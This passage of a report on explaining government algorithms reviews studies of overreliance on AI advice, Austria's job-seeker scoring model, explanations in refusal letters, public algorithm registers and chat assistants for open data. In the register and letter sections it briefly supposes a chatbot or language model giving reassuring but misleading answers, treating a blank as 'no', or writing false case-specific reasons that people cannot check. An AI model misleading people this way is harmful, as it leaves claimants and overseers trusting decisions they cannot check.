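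Warnings may help a little. According to Marusich and colleagues, Bo, Wan and Anderson compared several remedies in 2025 using logic questions from an American law school admission test. A disclaimer that stayed on the screen tended to help people rely on the language model appropriately, while other remedies reduced overreliance but slowed people down. The model's help raised people's accuracy by 10 per cent. But when the researchers made the model wrong half the time, people using it were 4 per cent less accurate than the model alone, so they failed to filter out its errors.

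Another remedy is to make people think before they see the AI's view, for example by having them wait or commit to an answer. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier study in which such measures reduced reliance on wrong advice but also on right advice. If both kinds of reliance fall equally, decisions improve only when more than half of the advice is wrong, as it is for the caseworker, only 20 of whose 100 flags are sound. Participants in the earlier study performed best in the conditions they liked and trusted least, so an agency that chose a design by user satisfaction might reject the one that worked. Asking for a first judgement is also not enough by itself, since participants in both the loan and headline experiments had to give one and were still swayed by wrong advice.

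A system can also present a question instead of a verdict. Danry and colleagues cite their own 2023 experiment, in which questions from an AI helped people recognise logically flawed statements better than explanations from a system that was always right did. For Daniel's file, the question might be, "If someone's income is irregular, does it follow that they are hiding earnings?"

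## Explaining a government algorithm to the people it affects

Most participants in the experiments described so far judged loans, headlines or mazes that did not affect their own lives. Job-seekers, benefit claimants and parents waiting for a daycare place have more at stake, and they may have questions that don't come up in a loan experiment, such as why the agency uses a model. Researchers have mostly studied these public decisions through interviews and surveys, so there is better evidence on what people ask and how fair they find a decision than on whether they can spot a mistake in it.

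### Austria's model of job-seekers' chances

In *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2023) explained a real government system, Austria's AMS algorithm, to 30 people. The algorithm, named after the initials of the country's public employment agency, was designed to predict how likely each job-seeker was to find work. A private company developed it between 2015 and 2021. The agency piloted it briefly in autumn 2018 but never put it into live use, and privacy objections halted it in 2021.

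The model used logistic regression, a standard statistical method that adds up a weight for each fact about a person and converts the total, *z*, into a probability:

chance of work = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*z*))

The facts included gender, age, citizenship, education, health impairments, previous occupations and the local job market. The model compared everyone with a standard group of young men with secondary schooling. It also included caring duties, such as looking after children, but only for women.

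Suppose the weights are as follows, though these numbers are invented. A man in the standard group has a total of 0.4, which gives him a 60 per cent chance. A woman who has care duties but is otherwise identical loses 0.2 for her gender and 0.3 for her care duties, so her total is −0.1 and her chance is 48 per cent. A man with the same care duties would still have a 60 per cent chance.

The system calculated each person's chance of having at least 90 days of unsubsidised work in the next seven months, and their chance of having at least 180 days in the next two years. Simple rules then sorted people into groups. Those with high chances would get less support, those with medium chances would get the regular support, and those with low chances would be referred to another facility. Teenagers, people with disabilities and people over 50 would get extra help whatever their score. An employee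 would confirm or correct each result.

In theory, therefore, the groups that the model marked down would receive more help. Allhutter and colleagues, who analysed the system in 2020, argued that in practice it could harm the support and treatment that job-seekers received. The effect depends on how the agency uses the scores, so nobody can judge it from the scores alone.

The model was also simple enough to explain completely. Its weights add up to the total, so a chart of them would be exact. It would show the woman that her care duties had lowered her total by 0.3, but not why care duties did not lower a man's total.

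### Reading, talking and clicking

All participants saw a flowchart that followed a fictional job-seeker, Hannah, through the process. Ten read comments on it, ten had the interviewer explain it aloud and could ask questions throughout, and ten clicked buttons on a web page to reveal the text. The information was the same in each case.

Participants then estimated the chances of three other job-seekers and judged whether the model and the employee had treated them fairly. They also explained in their own words how the model would handle a new case and why it would rank a man without care duties above a woman who had them. They could not look back at the explanation.

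Schmude and colleagues looked in these answers for six signs of understanding that come from research on teaching, such as explaining a subject, applying it, and reflecting on one's own beliefs. They did not mark the answers as right or wrong. No participant showed all six signs, though several combined up to four in one answer.

People who read the explanation as text had more trouble understanding it than those who received it in other forms. One car mechanic in the text group could not describe how the model worked, and judged its result fair because it matched his own view. Another mechanic of about the same age, who had heard the explanation in conversation, argued that the score was too low and wondered whether the employee was inexperienced. People in the conversation group talked more, related the system to their own lives more often and reflected more on their own views. People liked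 the clickable version, but it had little visible effect on the signs of understanding.

This is weak evidence that conversation works better, because the groups differed in other ways. The average age was 50 in the conversation group and 33 in the text group. Three people in the conversation group were looking for work, while nobody in the text group was. Job-seekers tended to respond with empathy for the people in the examples whatever the format, so this may explain part of the difference in results. People who talk more also have more chances to show signs of understanding.

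The conversation was with a human researcher, so the result doesn't apply to chatbots. In the experiment by Kruschel and colleagues, chatbots did no better than a fixed page of answers.

### What people want to know

Before agencies choose a format, they need to know which questions to answer. In *Information That Matters* (Schmude, Koesten and colleagues, 2024), 24 people asked the questions themselves. Half of them, mainly job-seekers and employment counsellors, considered the Austrian model. The other half, mainly retired people, considered a wristband that monitors older people and raises an alarm if they fall. Each person could question a researcher for two 15-minute periods before voting on whether to adopt the system. In the second period, they also had a list of questions that AI practitioners had found useful.

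The table shows some of their questions, how many times people asked each kind across both systems, and whether a SHAP chart could answer them.

| Question | Times asked | Could the chart answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| What errors and limits does the system have, and how reliable is it? | 51 | No |
| Which facts does it consider, and why? | 31 | It shows the facts, but not why the developers chose them |
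| How does it fit into the organisation, including who sees the data and how to correct a result? | 28 | No |
| How will the agency introduce and test it? | 19 | No |
| What is the purpose of using it? | 18 | No |
| How will it affect dealings between people, such as counsellor and job-seeker? | 14 | No |
| How would it handle this particular case? | 6 | Yes, if the chart is for that case |
| Who is responsible for it? | 4 | No |

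The counts are a poor guide to importance. People asked many of the technical questions only after receiving the practitioners' list, but they asked about the facts the model used mostly without prompting. They were also voting on a system rather than disputing a decision about themselves. Someone who has just lost a payment would probably ask less about testing and more about who is responsible and how to object. Even in this setting, one job-seeker wanted to see the results of any analysis of him and asked whether he would have a right of appeal, and a counsellor asked what the options for correction were.

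An agency could answer many of these questions once for everybody, for example in a public register of algorithms, but not the questions about Irene's own file.

People who saw high risks in a system tended to ask about the intentions behind it, while those who saw low risks tended to ask how to operate it. Schmude and colleagues point out that intentions are hard to explain neutrally and that agencies sometimes do not disclose a system's true purpose.

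### Learning more and feeling less sure

The abstract of *Information That Matters* reports that participants' confidence increased after the explanations. Confidence rose for nine of the 23 people who answered both times. Self-rated understanding rose for four and fell for six.

A fall is not necessarily a failure, since one job-seeker realised only through the conversation that he did not understand the system, and a counsellor who had been convinced at first came to think that something was missing. A retired participant attributed her good understanding of the wristband to the television programmes about artificial intelligence she watched when she could not sleep.

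Explanations can also turn people against a system. A counsellor asked what "regional labour market" meant in the Austrian model and learned that it also stood in for a person's place of residence, which she found discriminatory. Five people voted for the Austrian model, six voted against it and one refused to vote. Opinions of its risks and benefits changed a lot during the interviews, but in different directions, although everyone drew on the same prepared information. Eleven people voted for the wristband and one against, and opinions of it hardly changed.

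Schmude and colleagues consider using a language model to answer such questions but see several problems. Official sources can contradict each other, so somebody has to decide which ones the model should follow. The model would also have to present disputes about values fairly, and newcomers would have trouble spotting its mistakes. Several participants had also valued talking to a person.

Another problem is that some people would rather have a verdict from somebody they trust than an explanation. One job-seeker's first question to the researcher was, "Would you have said yes to this system?" The researchers had worded their prepared answers to avoid giving an opinion, but a chatbot might give one.

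### Explanation or access to the code

*Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) used survey experiments on imagined decisions to compare two kinds of openness, letting outsiders inspect the algorithm ("access") and explaining the outcome ("explanation"). It tested both on a refused visa, where the rules leave officials little discretion, and on a suspicion of welfare fraud, where officials have more.

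Explanations affected trust more than access did. Some of this effect extended to trust in the official who made the decision. The results differed between the visa and welfare cases, so an agency cannot assume that the same explanation will work everywhere.

Fang, Zhou and Chen (2025), in *A Replication of “Explaining Why the Computer Says No”*, repeated the study in China. They again found that explanations raised trust, but in China access did too, and the effects were larger where officials had more discretion. Together, the two studies are fairly good evidence that explanations raise trust, but how much access does is still unclear.

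Access to the code could still be important for oversight despite both results. Few visa applicants would read it, but an auditor or journalist could use it to find a fault that affects thousands of them. A survey of trust would not measure that benefit, and trust would rightly fall if the auditor found a serious fault.

### A sentence with no reason in it

*Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap* (Henning and Langenbach, 2024) has the most detailed figures on refusals. Its 4,250 participants, who matched the German population in age, gender and education, saw official decisions on three requests: an asylum seeker's to move closer to his sister, a mother's for a bilingual daycare place near her home, and a graduate's for a place on a master's course. Some participants learned that the decision was fully automated, while others saw a human signature.

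The researchers also varied the reasons given in the letters. In the daycare case, every letter told the mother that she would not get a place. One version gave no reason, and another added only that the authority allocates places under the "applicable regulations". A third stated the general rule, which refers to the capacity of the chosen centres. The two fullest versions stated the rule and added a sentence about her case. In one, this sentence told her that the centres she had chosen had no free places, which Henning and Langenbach call a causal reason. In the other, it was a counterfactual, that she could have had an offer if she had considered centres further away.

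Participants rated the fairness of each decision from 1 to 7. The table shows how much each addition raised the rating compared with a letter without reasons, averaged over the three cases.

| Addition to the letter | Human decision | Automated decision |
|---|---|---|
| Reference to "applicable regulations" | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| General rule | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| General rule and counterfactual | 0.74 | 1.10 |
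| General rule and causal reason | 0.82 | 1.22 |

People rated automated decisions 0.58 points lower than human ones when no reasons were given, but only about 0.2 points lower when the reason was specific to the case. This is good evidence that specific reasons make automated decisions seem fairer, including to people reading about a refusal.

The first row is the most worrying for oversight. The reference to "applicable regulations" gives the mother no information, since an authority always has to follow them, but it still raised the rating of automated decisions by about a quarter as much as a causal reason did. In the university case, when a human had made the decision, this empty reference scored significantly higher than the actual rule.

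The ratings are also a poor guide to which letter would help the mother most. In the daycare case, only the counterfactual shows her what to do next, but people found the causal reason significantly fairer, perhaps because the counterfactual sounds as if she should have chosen differently.

A Dutch study found a similar pattern with police advice. The Dutch police use a tool that assesses citizens' reports of online trade fraud, such as fake web shops, according to ALGOPOL's *Research into Value-Sensitive and Transparent Algorithmization in the Police* (2021). *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* tested a mock version of this tool. In the first experiment, with 717 people, some participants learned how the tool reached its recommendation, the reasons for it, or both. Every kind of explanation raised trust and made people more likely to follow the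 recommendation.

The second experiment, with 1,005 people, added instructions on how to get the outcome they wanted. *Trust in algorithmic recommendations* (2021), an earlier summary of the research, describes the effect of such instructions on trust as "limited but real". They could be worth having even if they didn't increase trust, because they show people what they can do about a disappointing answer.

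### The people in the surveys and the people on benefits

The German participants read about other people's requests, but their own circumstances still seem to have affected their ratings. In the daycare case, people with children rated the decision 0.15 points less fair than people without. The mother in the case might have rated it much less fair than they did.

Surveys of the general public may overstate how far an explanation would reassure the people affected by the decisions. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes research in which people who do not receive benefits systematically overestimated how much recipients trust AI in welfare decisions, even when paid for accurate guesses. Telling people they would have a right to appeal raised trust only slightly and did not overcome recipients' basic rejection of such systems.

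Appeal rights exist to get wrong decisions corrected, and they can do that even for a claimant who completely distrusts the agency.

### When the refusal is wrong

These surveys varied the explanation but not whether the decision was correct, so they cannot show whether reasons help people recognise a wrong refusal. In the daycare case, participants could not have recognised one anyway, because the mother cannot know whether the centres are really full. But if a clerk had entered the wrong centre, a letter naming her chosen centres would let her see the error at once. The maze study by Vasconcelos and colleagues also suggests this approach, since explanations helped when they made checking easy, and claimants can most easily check facts about themselves.

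A calculation shows why trust is the wrong measure here. Suppose an agency refuses 1,000 requests, 100 of them wrongly, and corrects every wrong refusal that someone appeals. The appeal rates are invented.

| Letter | Correct refusals appealed | Wrong refusals appealed | Total appeals | Errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasons | 20% | 20% | 200 | 20 |
| Reassuring but vague | 10% | 10% | 100 | 10 |
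| Lists the facts on file | 5% | 60% | 105 | 60 |

The vague letter leaves 90 wrong refusals standing, while the letter that lists the facts leaves 40. Both letters lead to about the same number of appeals, half as many as before. An agency that counted appeals, or asked people how fair they found the decision, might think the letters equally good.

Researchers could test this by basing some refusals on a wrong fact and recording which refusals people object to. If a language model writes the letters, they should also make some of the explanations false. Henning and Langenbach got their largest gains in ratings from one specific sentence about the case, and a language model can easily write one for every refusal. Participants couldn't check the sentence, so a false one would probably have raised their ratings just as much.

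### Officials who could catch the error

If claimants cannot see the error, the official handling the case is often the only person who can. In *Will Algorithms Blind People?*, Janssen, Hartog and colleagues (2020) compared people making government decisions without help, with explicit business rules, and with machine learning. Both the rules and the machine learning sometimes gave wrong suggestions.

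People made more correct decisions with an algorithm than without. The researchers conclude that explainable AI combined with experience helped people detect wrong suggestions, although even experienced participants missed some. This result is more encouraging than that of the loan experiment, possibly because experienced people can compare an explanation with what they already know. But explicit rules and machine learning differ in more than how easy they are to explain, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of an explanation. A clearer test would give officials the same model with and without an explanation.

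Experience can also make people worse at checking an algorithm's advice. *'Just like I thought'* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) found that police officers followed AI recommendations that confirmed what they already thought, rather than following recommendations blindly. Officers could therefore reject a bad recommendation if their judgement was sound, but they could also ignore a good one because of prejudice.

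The outcome for Irene would then depend largely on the caseworker's first impression. If he thought her request looked honest, he might question a flag against it. If he already suspected her, he would be more likely to accept the flag. An explanation that mentioned her new bank account could then strengthen his suspicion, even if the agency had recorded the wrong date.

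## Public registers of government algorithms

If Irene suspected a model had flagged her request, she could look for the model in an algorithm register, a public list describing the algorithms a government uses. Amsterdam and Helsinki published the first city registers in September 2020. By 2024 there were 69 registers worldwide, according to a count cited in *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026). DWP's public description of its Universal Credit advances model is an entry of this kind.

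The agency that uses a system normally writes the entry about it, and nobody independent has to check the text.

The Dutch government wants its national register to increase trust in government and make the government easier for the public to check. These aims can conflict. An entry showing a high error rate would help people check the government but would probably lower their trust in it.

Publishing a register entry can lead to a correction only if someone finds the entry, notices a possible problem, gets enough information to confirm it, and takes it to an official or a court with the power to act. Publication makes the system easier to find, but the later steps depend on what the entry contains and who reads it.

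### One entry, field by field

*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* examines the register entry for Avola, software that helps caseworkers in a Dutch municipality decide who is eligible for welfare benefits. The municipality's register lists 18 systems in use and two retired ones.

Avola is a business rule engine, which applies explicit tests to the facts on file rather than learning patterns from past cases. A private company built it, legal experts check that its rules match the law, and a caseworker makes the final decision. Suppose the law bars people with savings above €8,000 from a benefit, and an applicant's file shows €9,000. The software could show the exact rule and figure that count against her. In principle, that makes a rule engine much easier to explain than Irene's risk score.

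The official responsible for Avola gives information to the staff who maintain the register. The table shows what an ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the municipality, could learn from the result.

| Part of the entry | What an ombudsman can learn | What remains unanswered |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and status | Avola helps to determine eligibility, is in use and counts as high risk | How the software works in practice |
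| Legal basis | Which articles of law it applies | How the developers turned them into rules and tested the result |
| Data | Which datasets it uses | Whether applicants know this, and what happens if a record is out of date |
| Human role | A caseworker has the final say | How much time caseworkers have, and how easily they can disagree with Avola |
| Risk assessments | The municipality assessed the effects on data protection and fundamental rights | When, with whom, for which version, and with what result |
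| Complaints and requests for documents | Both routes exist | Which department handles a request, and what happens to a complaint |

An ombudsman could use this entry to look up the relevant law and ask for the two assessments by name. To tell whether Avola had handled Noor's case correctly, she would also need Noor's file, the rule Avola applied and the version of the software in use that day.

### Why the entry raised more questions

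Eight people took part in the study: four municipal employees, two researchers from the ombudsman's office, and one adviser from each of two civil society organisations, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law and the Open State Foundation. No claimants, caseworkers or software developers took part. The research team drew a map of Avola and the bodies that oversee it, based mainly on the register entry. Six participants then added to the map and marked what they could not work out. Municipal staff and outsiders did this in separate three-hour workshops.

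The civil society advisers added complaint routes that the entry had left out, including the courts and the data protection authority. They also asked what Avola's incident reports contained. The entry did not make clear whether these described mistakes in people's cases or only software faults.

The ombudsman's staff added the least, because the map showed the system and they wanted to know how the system affected the citizen. One of them said the register gives "the illusion of explanatory power". The other pointed out that the contact between citizen and caseworker was "the only human connection" on the map.

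The municipality then let the researchers read the fundamental rights assessment, which the public could get only through a freedom of information request. The researchers found no evidence of rights violations. But in response to a question on the form about how it measured Avola's errors, the municipality wrote that they were too marginal to quantify. It had little basis for calling them marginal without counting them. An employee's account suggests that the staff lacked the time or expertise to do the assessment properly.

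The researchers used a method from safety engineering to work out how such gaps could combine. In Noor's case, her savings might have fallen to €5,000 while the file still shows €9,000, so Avola would apply the right rule to the wrong fact. The caseworker, who thinks of Avola as the law in software form, would accept the result. Noor's complaint would go to the same caseworker. Because nobody tracks errors, ten similar complaints would look unrelated. The ombudsman would ask for the assessment and read that "legal tests" took place, but find no description of them. A campaign group that wanted to sue would lack evidence.

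The study does not show that this hypothetical chain of events has happened to anyone. It also had only eight participants and one register entry, which is too few to show how useful registers are in general. However, the gaps in the entry are easier to verify than the participants' opinions. The entry records the assessments only with a "Yes". A date, a version number and a summary of the findings would have answered several of the participants' questions.

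### Missing fields and missing answers

An entry can be uninformative because the form has no field for something or because the agency left the field blank. Das and Guha (2026), in *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers*, separate the two. They collected 8,368 records covering 72 countries, from national registers and international collections, and sorted the fields into 23 kinds of information. They left out city registers such as the one that lists Avola. The table shows how many of the 16 sources have a field for each kind. (The paper also gives the number of sources as 17, but its 120 pairwise comparisons imply 16.)

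| Information | Sources with a field for it |
|---|---|
| Name and responsible organisation | 16 |
| Type of technology | 15 |
| Description | 14 |
| Stage, such as pilot or in use | 14 |
| Risks | 2 (Netherlands, United States) |
| Legal basis | 2 (France, Netherlands) |
| External evaluation | 2 (France, United States) |
| How to appeal | 1 (United States) |

Most registers therefore tell a claimant that a system exists but have no place to tell her how to challenge its results.

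The American inventory has 21 of the 23 kinds of field, and agencies fill in an average of 54.9 per cent of them, or between 11 and 12 per entry. Argentina's has only five, all complete. The average American entry therefore contains more than twice as many answers as an Argentine one, despite being less complete. Completeness is a poor measure of how much a register discloses, because a government could reach 100 per cent by removing every difficult question.

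Canada's register shows that the form of a register matters a great deal. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) analysed all 409 systems that 42 federal organisations had listed when the register appeared in November 2025. One researcher coded the descriptions with a framework covering the algorithm, the organisation around it and the judgement of its staff, and all four researchers then discussed the codes until they agreed. About 86 per cent of the systems are for government employees, 39 per cent were already in production, and 24.4 per cent of the entries do not specify the system's data.

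The descriptions focus on speed and technical capability. They rarely cover how staff learn to use a system, how uncertain its output is, or how an official should weigh that output against other evidence. For example, the border agency's Fuzzy Search flags travellers and goods as high risk using 28 banks of personal data, but its entry contains almost nothing about how officers review a flag.

The paper calls these omissions "bureaucratic silences". Many officials may simply have filled in the form they were given, since the fields the paper describes include none for training, error rates or appeals. The term may therefore wrongly suggest that agencies chose to conceal something. The paper does not count how many entries lack each kind of information. Missing information matters a lot for Fuzzy Search but may hardly matter for a translation tool.

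Registers can also omit whole systems. Chinook, a tool that Canada's immigration department uses to process visa applications, does not appear under that name. Das, Tessono and colleagues could not tell whether the department had left it out or listed it under another name. Peljto and colleagues report that more than half of Dutch municipalities had registered nothing when Esther Nieuwenhuizen studied them, and only 5 per cent of entries included a fundamental rights assessment.

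A register can also miss systems because of how it defines AI. European Commission guidelines give logistic regression, the method behind Austria's model of job-seekers' chances of finding work, as an example of a method that is not AI. A register that covered only AI in this sense could leave that model out.

Germany has no national register, so Peljto and colleagues examined the two closest substitutes. They turned a 2025 proposal for a German register into checklists and marked each item as met, partly met, not met or impossible to check from outside. One platform, Marktplatz der KI-Möglichkeiten (MaKI), covers public administration. In May 2026 it described 115 active systems and 205 that were planned, in development or retired. A footnote puts the active share at two thirds, which does not match these counts. The other platform, Plattform Lernende Systeme, lists 1,305 AI projects. It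 has no information on risk assessments, which is less surprising because the projects are mainly from research and industry.

MaKI's field for data protection assessments was empty for every system the researchers analysed. Agencies take part voluntarily and do not have to explain why they leave a field blank. The checklist results are less useful as an overall score because, as the researchers acknowledge, a missing logo counts as much as a missing rights assessment.

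### When the answers change

An entry can also become less informative over time. *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026) compared the inventories for 2023, 2024 and 2025. The number of entries grew from 710 to 3,611, while the number of fields rose from 10 to 62 and then fell to 36. One of the questions removed in 2025 was whether a system could act without direct human involvement.

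The 2024 file had no identification numbers, so the researchers had to work out which 2024 and 2025 entries described the same system. They matched identical titles, used software to find other possible pairs, and checked the likely ones by hand. This gave 1,332 systems that appeared in both years.

In 2024 agencies had classified 272 of these as affecting people's rights or safety. The next year the government replaced that category with "high-impact", and agencies had to decide which systems belonged in it:

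| Category in 2025 | Systems | What the agency then had to provide |
|---|---|---|
| High-impact | 228 | Answers on testing, monitoring, training and appeals, if the system was in use |
| Presumed high-impact, but judged not to be | 16 | A written justification |
| Not high-impact | 28 | No justification |

Most systems stayed in the top category. But agencies could move a system out of it entirely without giving a reason, and for 18 of the 28 they gave none. Where the rules did require a justification, agencies often reused standard wording. Across the whole 2025 inventory, 109 justifications contained only 69 different texts, and the Department of Justice used the same sentence for all 32 of its systems.

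Totals can hide such changes. Of 485 systems whose agencies had to state in both years whether they used personal information, 102 had an answer only in the second year and 90 only in the first, so the number with answers rose by just 12. The Department of Justice accounted for 100 of the new answers, and the Department of Veterans Affairs for 76 of those that disappeared.

In 2024, the entry for the Care Assessment Needs Score, one of the veterans' systems, listed patients' medical conditions and laboratory results as data, and race, sex and age among the model's inputs. In 2025, all of these fields were blank. The department may still have had its safeguards in place. It completed its risk-management answers for most systems after a deadline in April 2026, but the central file did not mark those answers as pending.

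The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) changed what it reported about its Hurricane Score, which estimates how likely non-citizens are to miss required check-ins while living outside detention. In 2024 DHS named false positives and bias as risks and described an established process for contesting the outcome. In 2025 it named only false positives and said the law precluded an appeal, without explaining either change.

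DHS revised its inventory again in July 2026. According to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers*, DHS's border agency moved an identity-checking tool for travellers out of the high-impact category without giving a justification, and deleted the risk information it had already published. In October, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford argued in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (2026) that DHS and its immigration enforcement agency, ICE, had failed to meet even the government's minimal standards.

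### What registers have brought to light

DHS also provides the best evidence for registers. Its January 2026 inventory listed more than 200 uses of AI. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* used the inventory to identify 25 uses that ICE had added since the previous summer. Three were products of the technology company Palantir, which had never appeared in the inventory before. FedScoop's *Homeland Security reveals new AI use cases* reported that an earlier update had listed a facial recognition system at ICE for the first time.

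The inventory also contained the first official confirmation that Mobile Fortify, ICE's facial recognition app, relies on technology from NEC, as Biometric Update's *ICE facial recognition app Mobile Fortify powered by NEC* reports. Journalists at 404 Media had already uncovered the app by other means, and the inventory added to their reporting.

An incomplete entry can still be useful because it commits the agency to an official statement that others can check and dispute. In its inventory, DHS classified ELITE, one of the Palantir tools, as not high-impact because it only produces addresses in a standard format. *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts* (Hendrix, 2026) compares the inventory with 404 Media's account of the tool's user guide, which describes a map of potential deportation targets with a dossier on each person. New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing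 Its AI Inventory* argues for keeping the inventory despite its many missing answers.

Auditors have used the inventories too. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of the 20 agency inventories it reviewed in 2023. It later recommended that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) verify the accuracy of its submissions. DHS agreed, but GAO still lists the recommendation as open.

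It is much harder to find a case in which an entry led an agency to correct a decision or withdraw a system. DHS retired the Hurricane Score in its July 2026 update, after critics had written about it, but there is no evidence that the criticism was the reason. The White House budget office had ordered agencies to discontinue high-impact systems that did not meet its safety requirements by April, which could equally explain the withdrawal.

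Registers may provide some of their benefit before anyone outside government reads an entry. Nieuwenhuizen found that registration made Dutch civil servants consider whether a system was justified, what its legal basis was and how they managed its risks. The watchdogs and oversight bodies in her study found the published information of limited use. If a form prompts an official to fix a problem before publication, the public record will not show the correction, so a search for visible corrections probably understates what registers achieve.

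### What a chatbot could add

An agency could put a chatbot over its register to make the entries easier to read. None of the register studies describes such a tool, although MaKI lets people search and export its entries. A chatbot with access only to the register could repeat what agencies had disclosed, but it could not supply the missing facts. Its answers could still vary a great deal in how much they misled people:

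| Question | An answer that could mislead | A more careful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Has anyone checked whether Avola respects people's rights? | Yes, the municipality has carried out an assessment. | The municipality reports an assessment but gives no date or findings. You can request the document. |
| Does the Care Assessment Needs Score use personal information? | No. | The department left this blank in 2025. In 2024 it answered no, but listed patients' laboratory results among the data. |
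| Can people appeal against a Hurricane Score? | No, the law precludes it. | DHS gave that answer in 2025. In 2024 it described a process for contesting the outcome. It has not explained the change. |

The short answer about Avola is true, but it may reassure people without good reason, much as the words "applicable regulations" made refusals seem fairer in Henning and Langenbach's survey. For the Care Assessment Needs Score, a chatbot that treated a blank as a "no" would be making up an answer, while one that accurately repeated the 2024 entry would pass on a claim that is hard to reconcile with the data listed beside it.

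A chatbot would need the earlier releases, and a reliable way to link their entries, to give the careful answers about the American systems. Software can propose the links, but mistakes are likely. Das, Vashistha and colleagues used a program that suggested a "Climate Change Assessment Tool" had become a "DHS Asset Assessment Tool", and a human reviewer rejected the match. A chatbot that accepted it would attribute one system's safeguards to another.

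A language model could also help auditors by listing blank answers, finding justifications that agencies copied from one system to another, and comparing each new release with the previous one. Ordinary code could do much of this, and auditors could check the results against the files.

Systems missing from the register are a harder problem. A chatbot built on Canada's register might answer "no" if someone asked whether the government uses Chinook for visa applications. It could correctly say only that it found no entry under that name.

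## Chat assistants for open government data

Governments publish data about their work, such as payments to suppliers, building permits and energy imports, on websites called open data portals. Few people manage to use these portals to check what a government does, although they are open to anyone. Schelhorn, Gnewuch and Maedche (2026), in *Effective use of open data portals for social good*, used focus groups with citizens and interviews with municipal staff to find out why. People got lost in large catalogues, often needed the exact official term to find a table, and could not analyse the raw file once they had it.

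A chat assistant lets people ask questions in their own words. Blavatnik School of Government's *Can generative AI make public finance truly accessible?* describes a Brazilian pilot from 2023 that used GPT-3.5 to answer questions about public finance and was right 75 per cent of the time. Quinlan's *Cities are giving their AI chatbots a new dimension* (2026) reports that American cities are now connecting chatbots to their map data. These assistants give figures that people can recalculate, unlike chatbots that answer from guidance and law.

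### From a question to a figure

Suppose Leila, an invented resident, asks how much her city spent on outside consultants in 2025. A typical assistant would go through these steps:

| Step | What the assistant does | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Find datasets | Searches the descriptions of all the city's datasets | It picks the planned budget instead of actual payments |
| Read the structure | Looks up the columns of the chosen table | It takes the date of the contract for the date of payment |
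| Write a query or code | Writes instructions to select and add up the payments | It takes the largest payment instead of the total |
| Run it | A database or other software calculates the result | The table is an old copy |
| Draw a chart | Plots the result, perhaps beside earlier years | It compares a full year with half a year |
| Write the answer | Turns the result into a sentence | It gets the unit wrong or adds a reason that is not in the data |

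The search usually works by meaning. Software converts each dataset's description, and Leila's question, into a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, so the search can match a question about bicycles to a dataset labelled "urban cycling".

Leaving calculations to ordinary software avoids counting mistakes by the language model. The Open Knowledge Foundation, a non-profit that promotes open data, gives an example in which a language model counted 42 items where there were 41. A database would count correctly, but it would still add up the wrong rows if the language model's query selected them. When code crashes, users can see that something is wrong, but most of the other errors in the table produce a plausible-looking figure with a source beside it.

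### 199 questions about Zurich

*OGD4All* (Siebenmann, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant for the City of Zurich's open data, much of which is maps in formats that normally require specialist software. The assistant writes Python code, and users can view all of this code, along with its search terms and links to the datasets. If the search finds no suitable dataset, it tells the user and stops.

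The researchers wrote the test themselves. It has 169 questions with answers that they checked by hand, and another 30 that have no answer in the city's data. They built the 169 questions from 70 templates, so several may differ only in the name of a district. The answers come from 55 datasets, but the assistant had to search among 430. Nearly a third of the answerable questions required combining at least two datasets.

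The paper's two main figures come from separate tests of GPT-4.1, the best of 11 language models. In the first, its search found 94 per cent of the relevant datasets. In the second, the researchers supplied the correct datasets, and it answered all but three of the 169 questions correctly (98.2 per cent). The researchers do not report how often the whole process worked from question to answer. If a missing dataset always leads to a wrong answer, the rate would be at most about 92 per cent (0.94 × 0.98).

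GPT-4.1 also identified nearly all of the 30 unanswerable questions. This is encouraging, but even a perfect score on so few questions would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 10 per cent.

Results depended heavily on the language model. GPT-4.1-mini got 91.7 per cent of the answers right at a fifteenth of the cost, while four models that a city could download and run itself got 61 to 69 per cent right. Municipal experts saw this as a dilemma, because relying on a foreign company's model conflicts with the city's control over its own data and services. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the gap may have changed.

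The test leaves out much of what would happen in real use. Every test question had one precise answer, but Leila's question is ambiguous because "outside consultants" might or might not include auditors and IT contractors. Another language model graded the written answers, and nobody graded the maps and charts. No citizens took part. Six experts from the city administration watched a four-minute video and filled in a questionnaire. Their main worry was that wrong information would damage public trust.

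Siebenmann and colleagues report that none of GPT-4.1's errors came from made-up data, and argue that the visible code lets people audit errors. The answer to one question, about the percentage of public parking spaces that are for disabled people, was always slightly off because the datasets overlapped. Readers can verify this in the code only if they know Python and suspect the overlap. An auditor might, but most of the citizens the researchers designed the assistant for would not.

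### An experiment with Texan citizens

Schelhorn and colleagues tested whether citizens get correct answers with such an assistant. They started from a theory of effective use, under which people need easy access to a system's information, and that information has to be complete, clear, correct and meaningful. They measured the second condition, called representational fidelity, with four questionnaire items, so the results are closer to perceived understanding than to tested understanding.

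The first prototype, built on GPT-3.5, showed users the database queries and tables behind each answer. Eight civil servants in a German city tried it and found it fast, but it sometimes took figures from the wrong column. They thought the queries made it look like an "expert tool" and wanted more context about the data, such as whether an employment figure includes civil servants and the self-employed.

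For the second version, the researchers switched to GPT-5 mini and 89 popular datasets from the Texas state portal. They replaced the technical display with explanations in ordinary language, in three parts:

- The first part gives the search terms and the tables that the search found.
- The second shows which tables' structures the assistant inspected and why it chose them.
- The third describes the database query in words and shows the result.

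A summary of each step appears automatically, and users can click for details. A catalogue beside the chat lists the datasets, with descriptions and tables that users can filter and sort.

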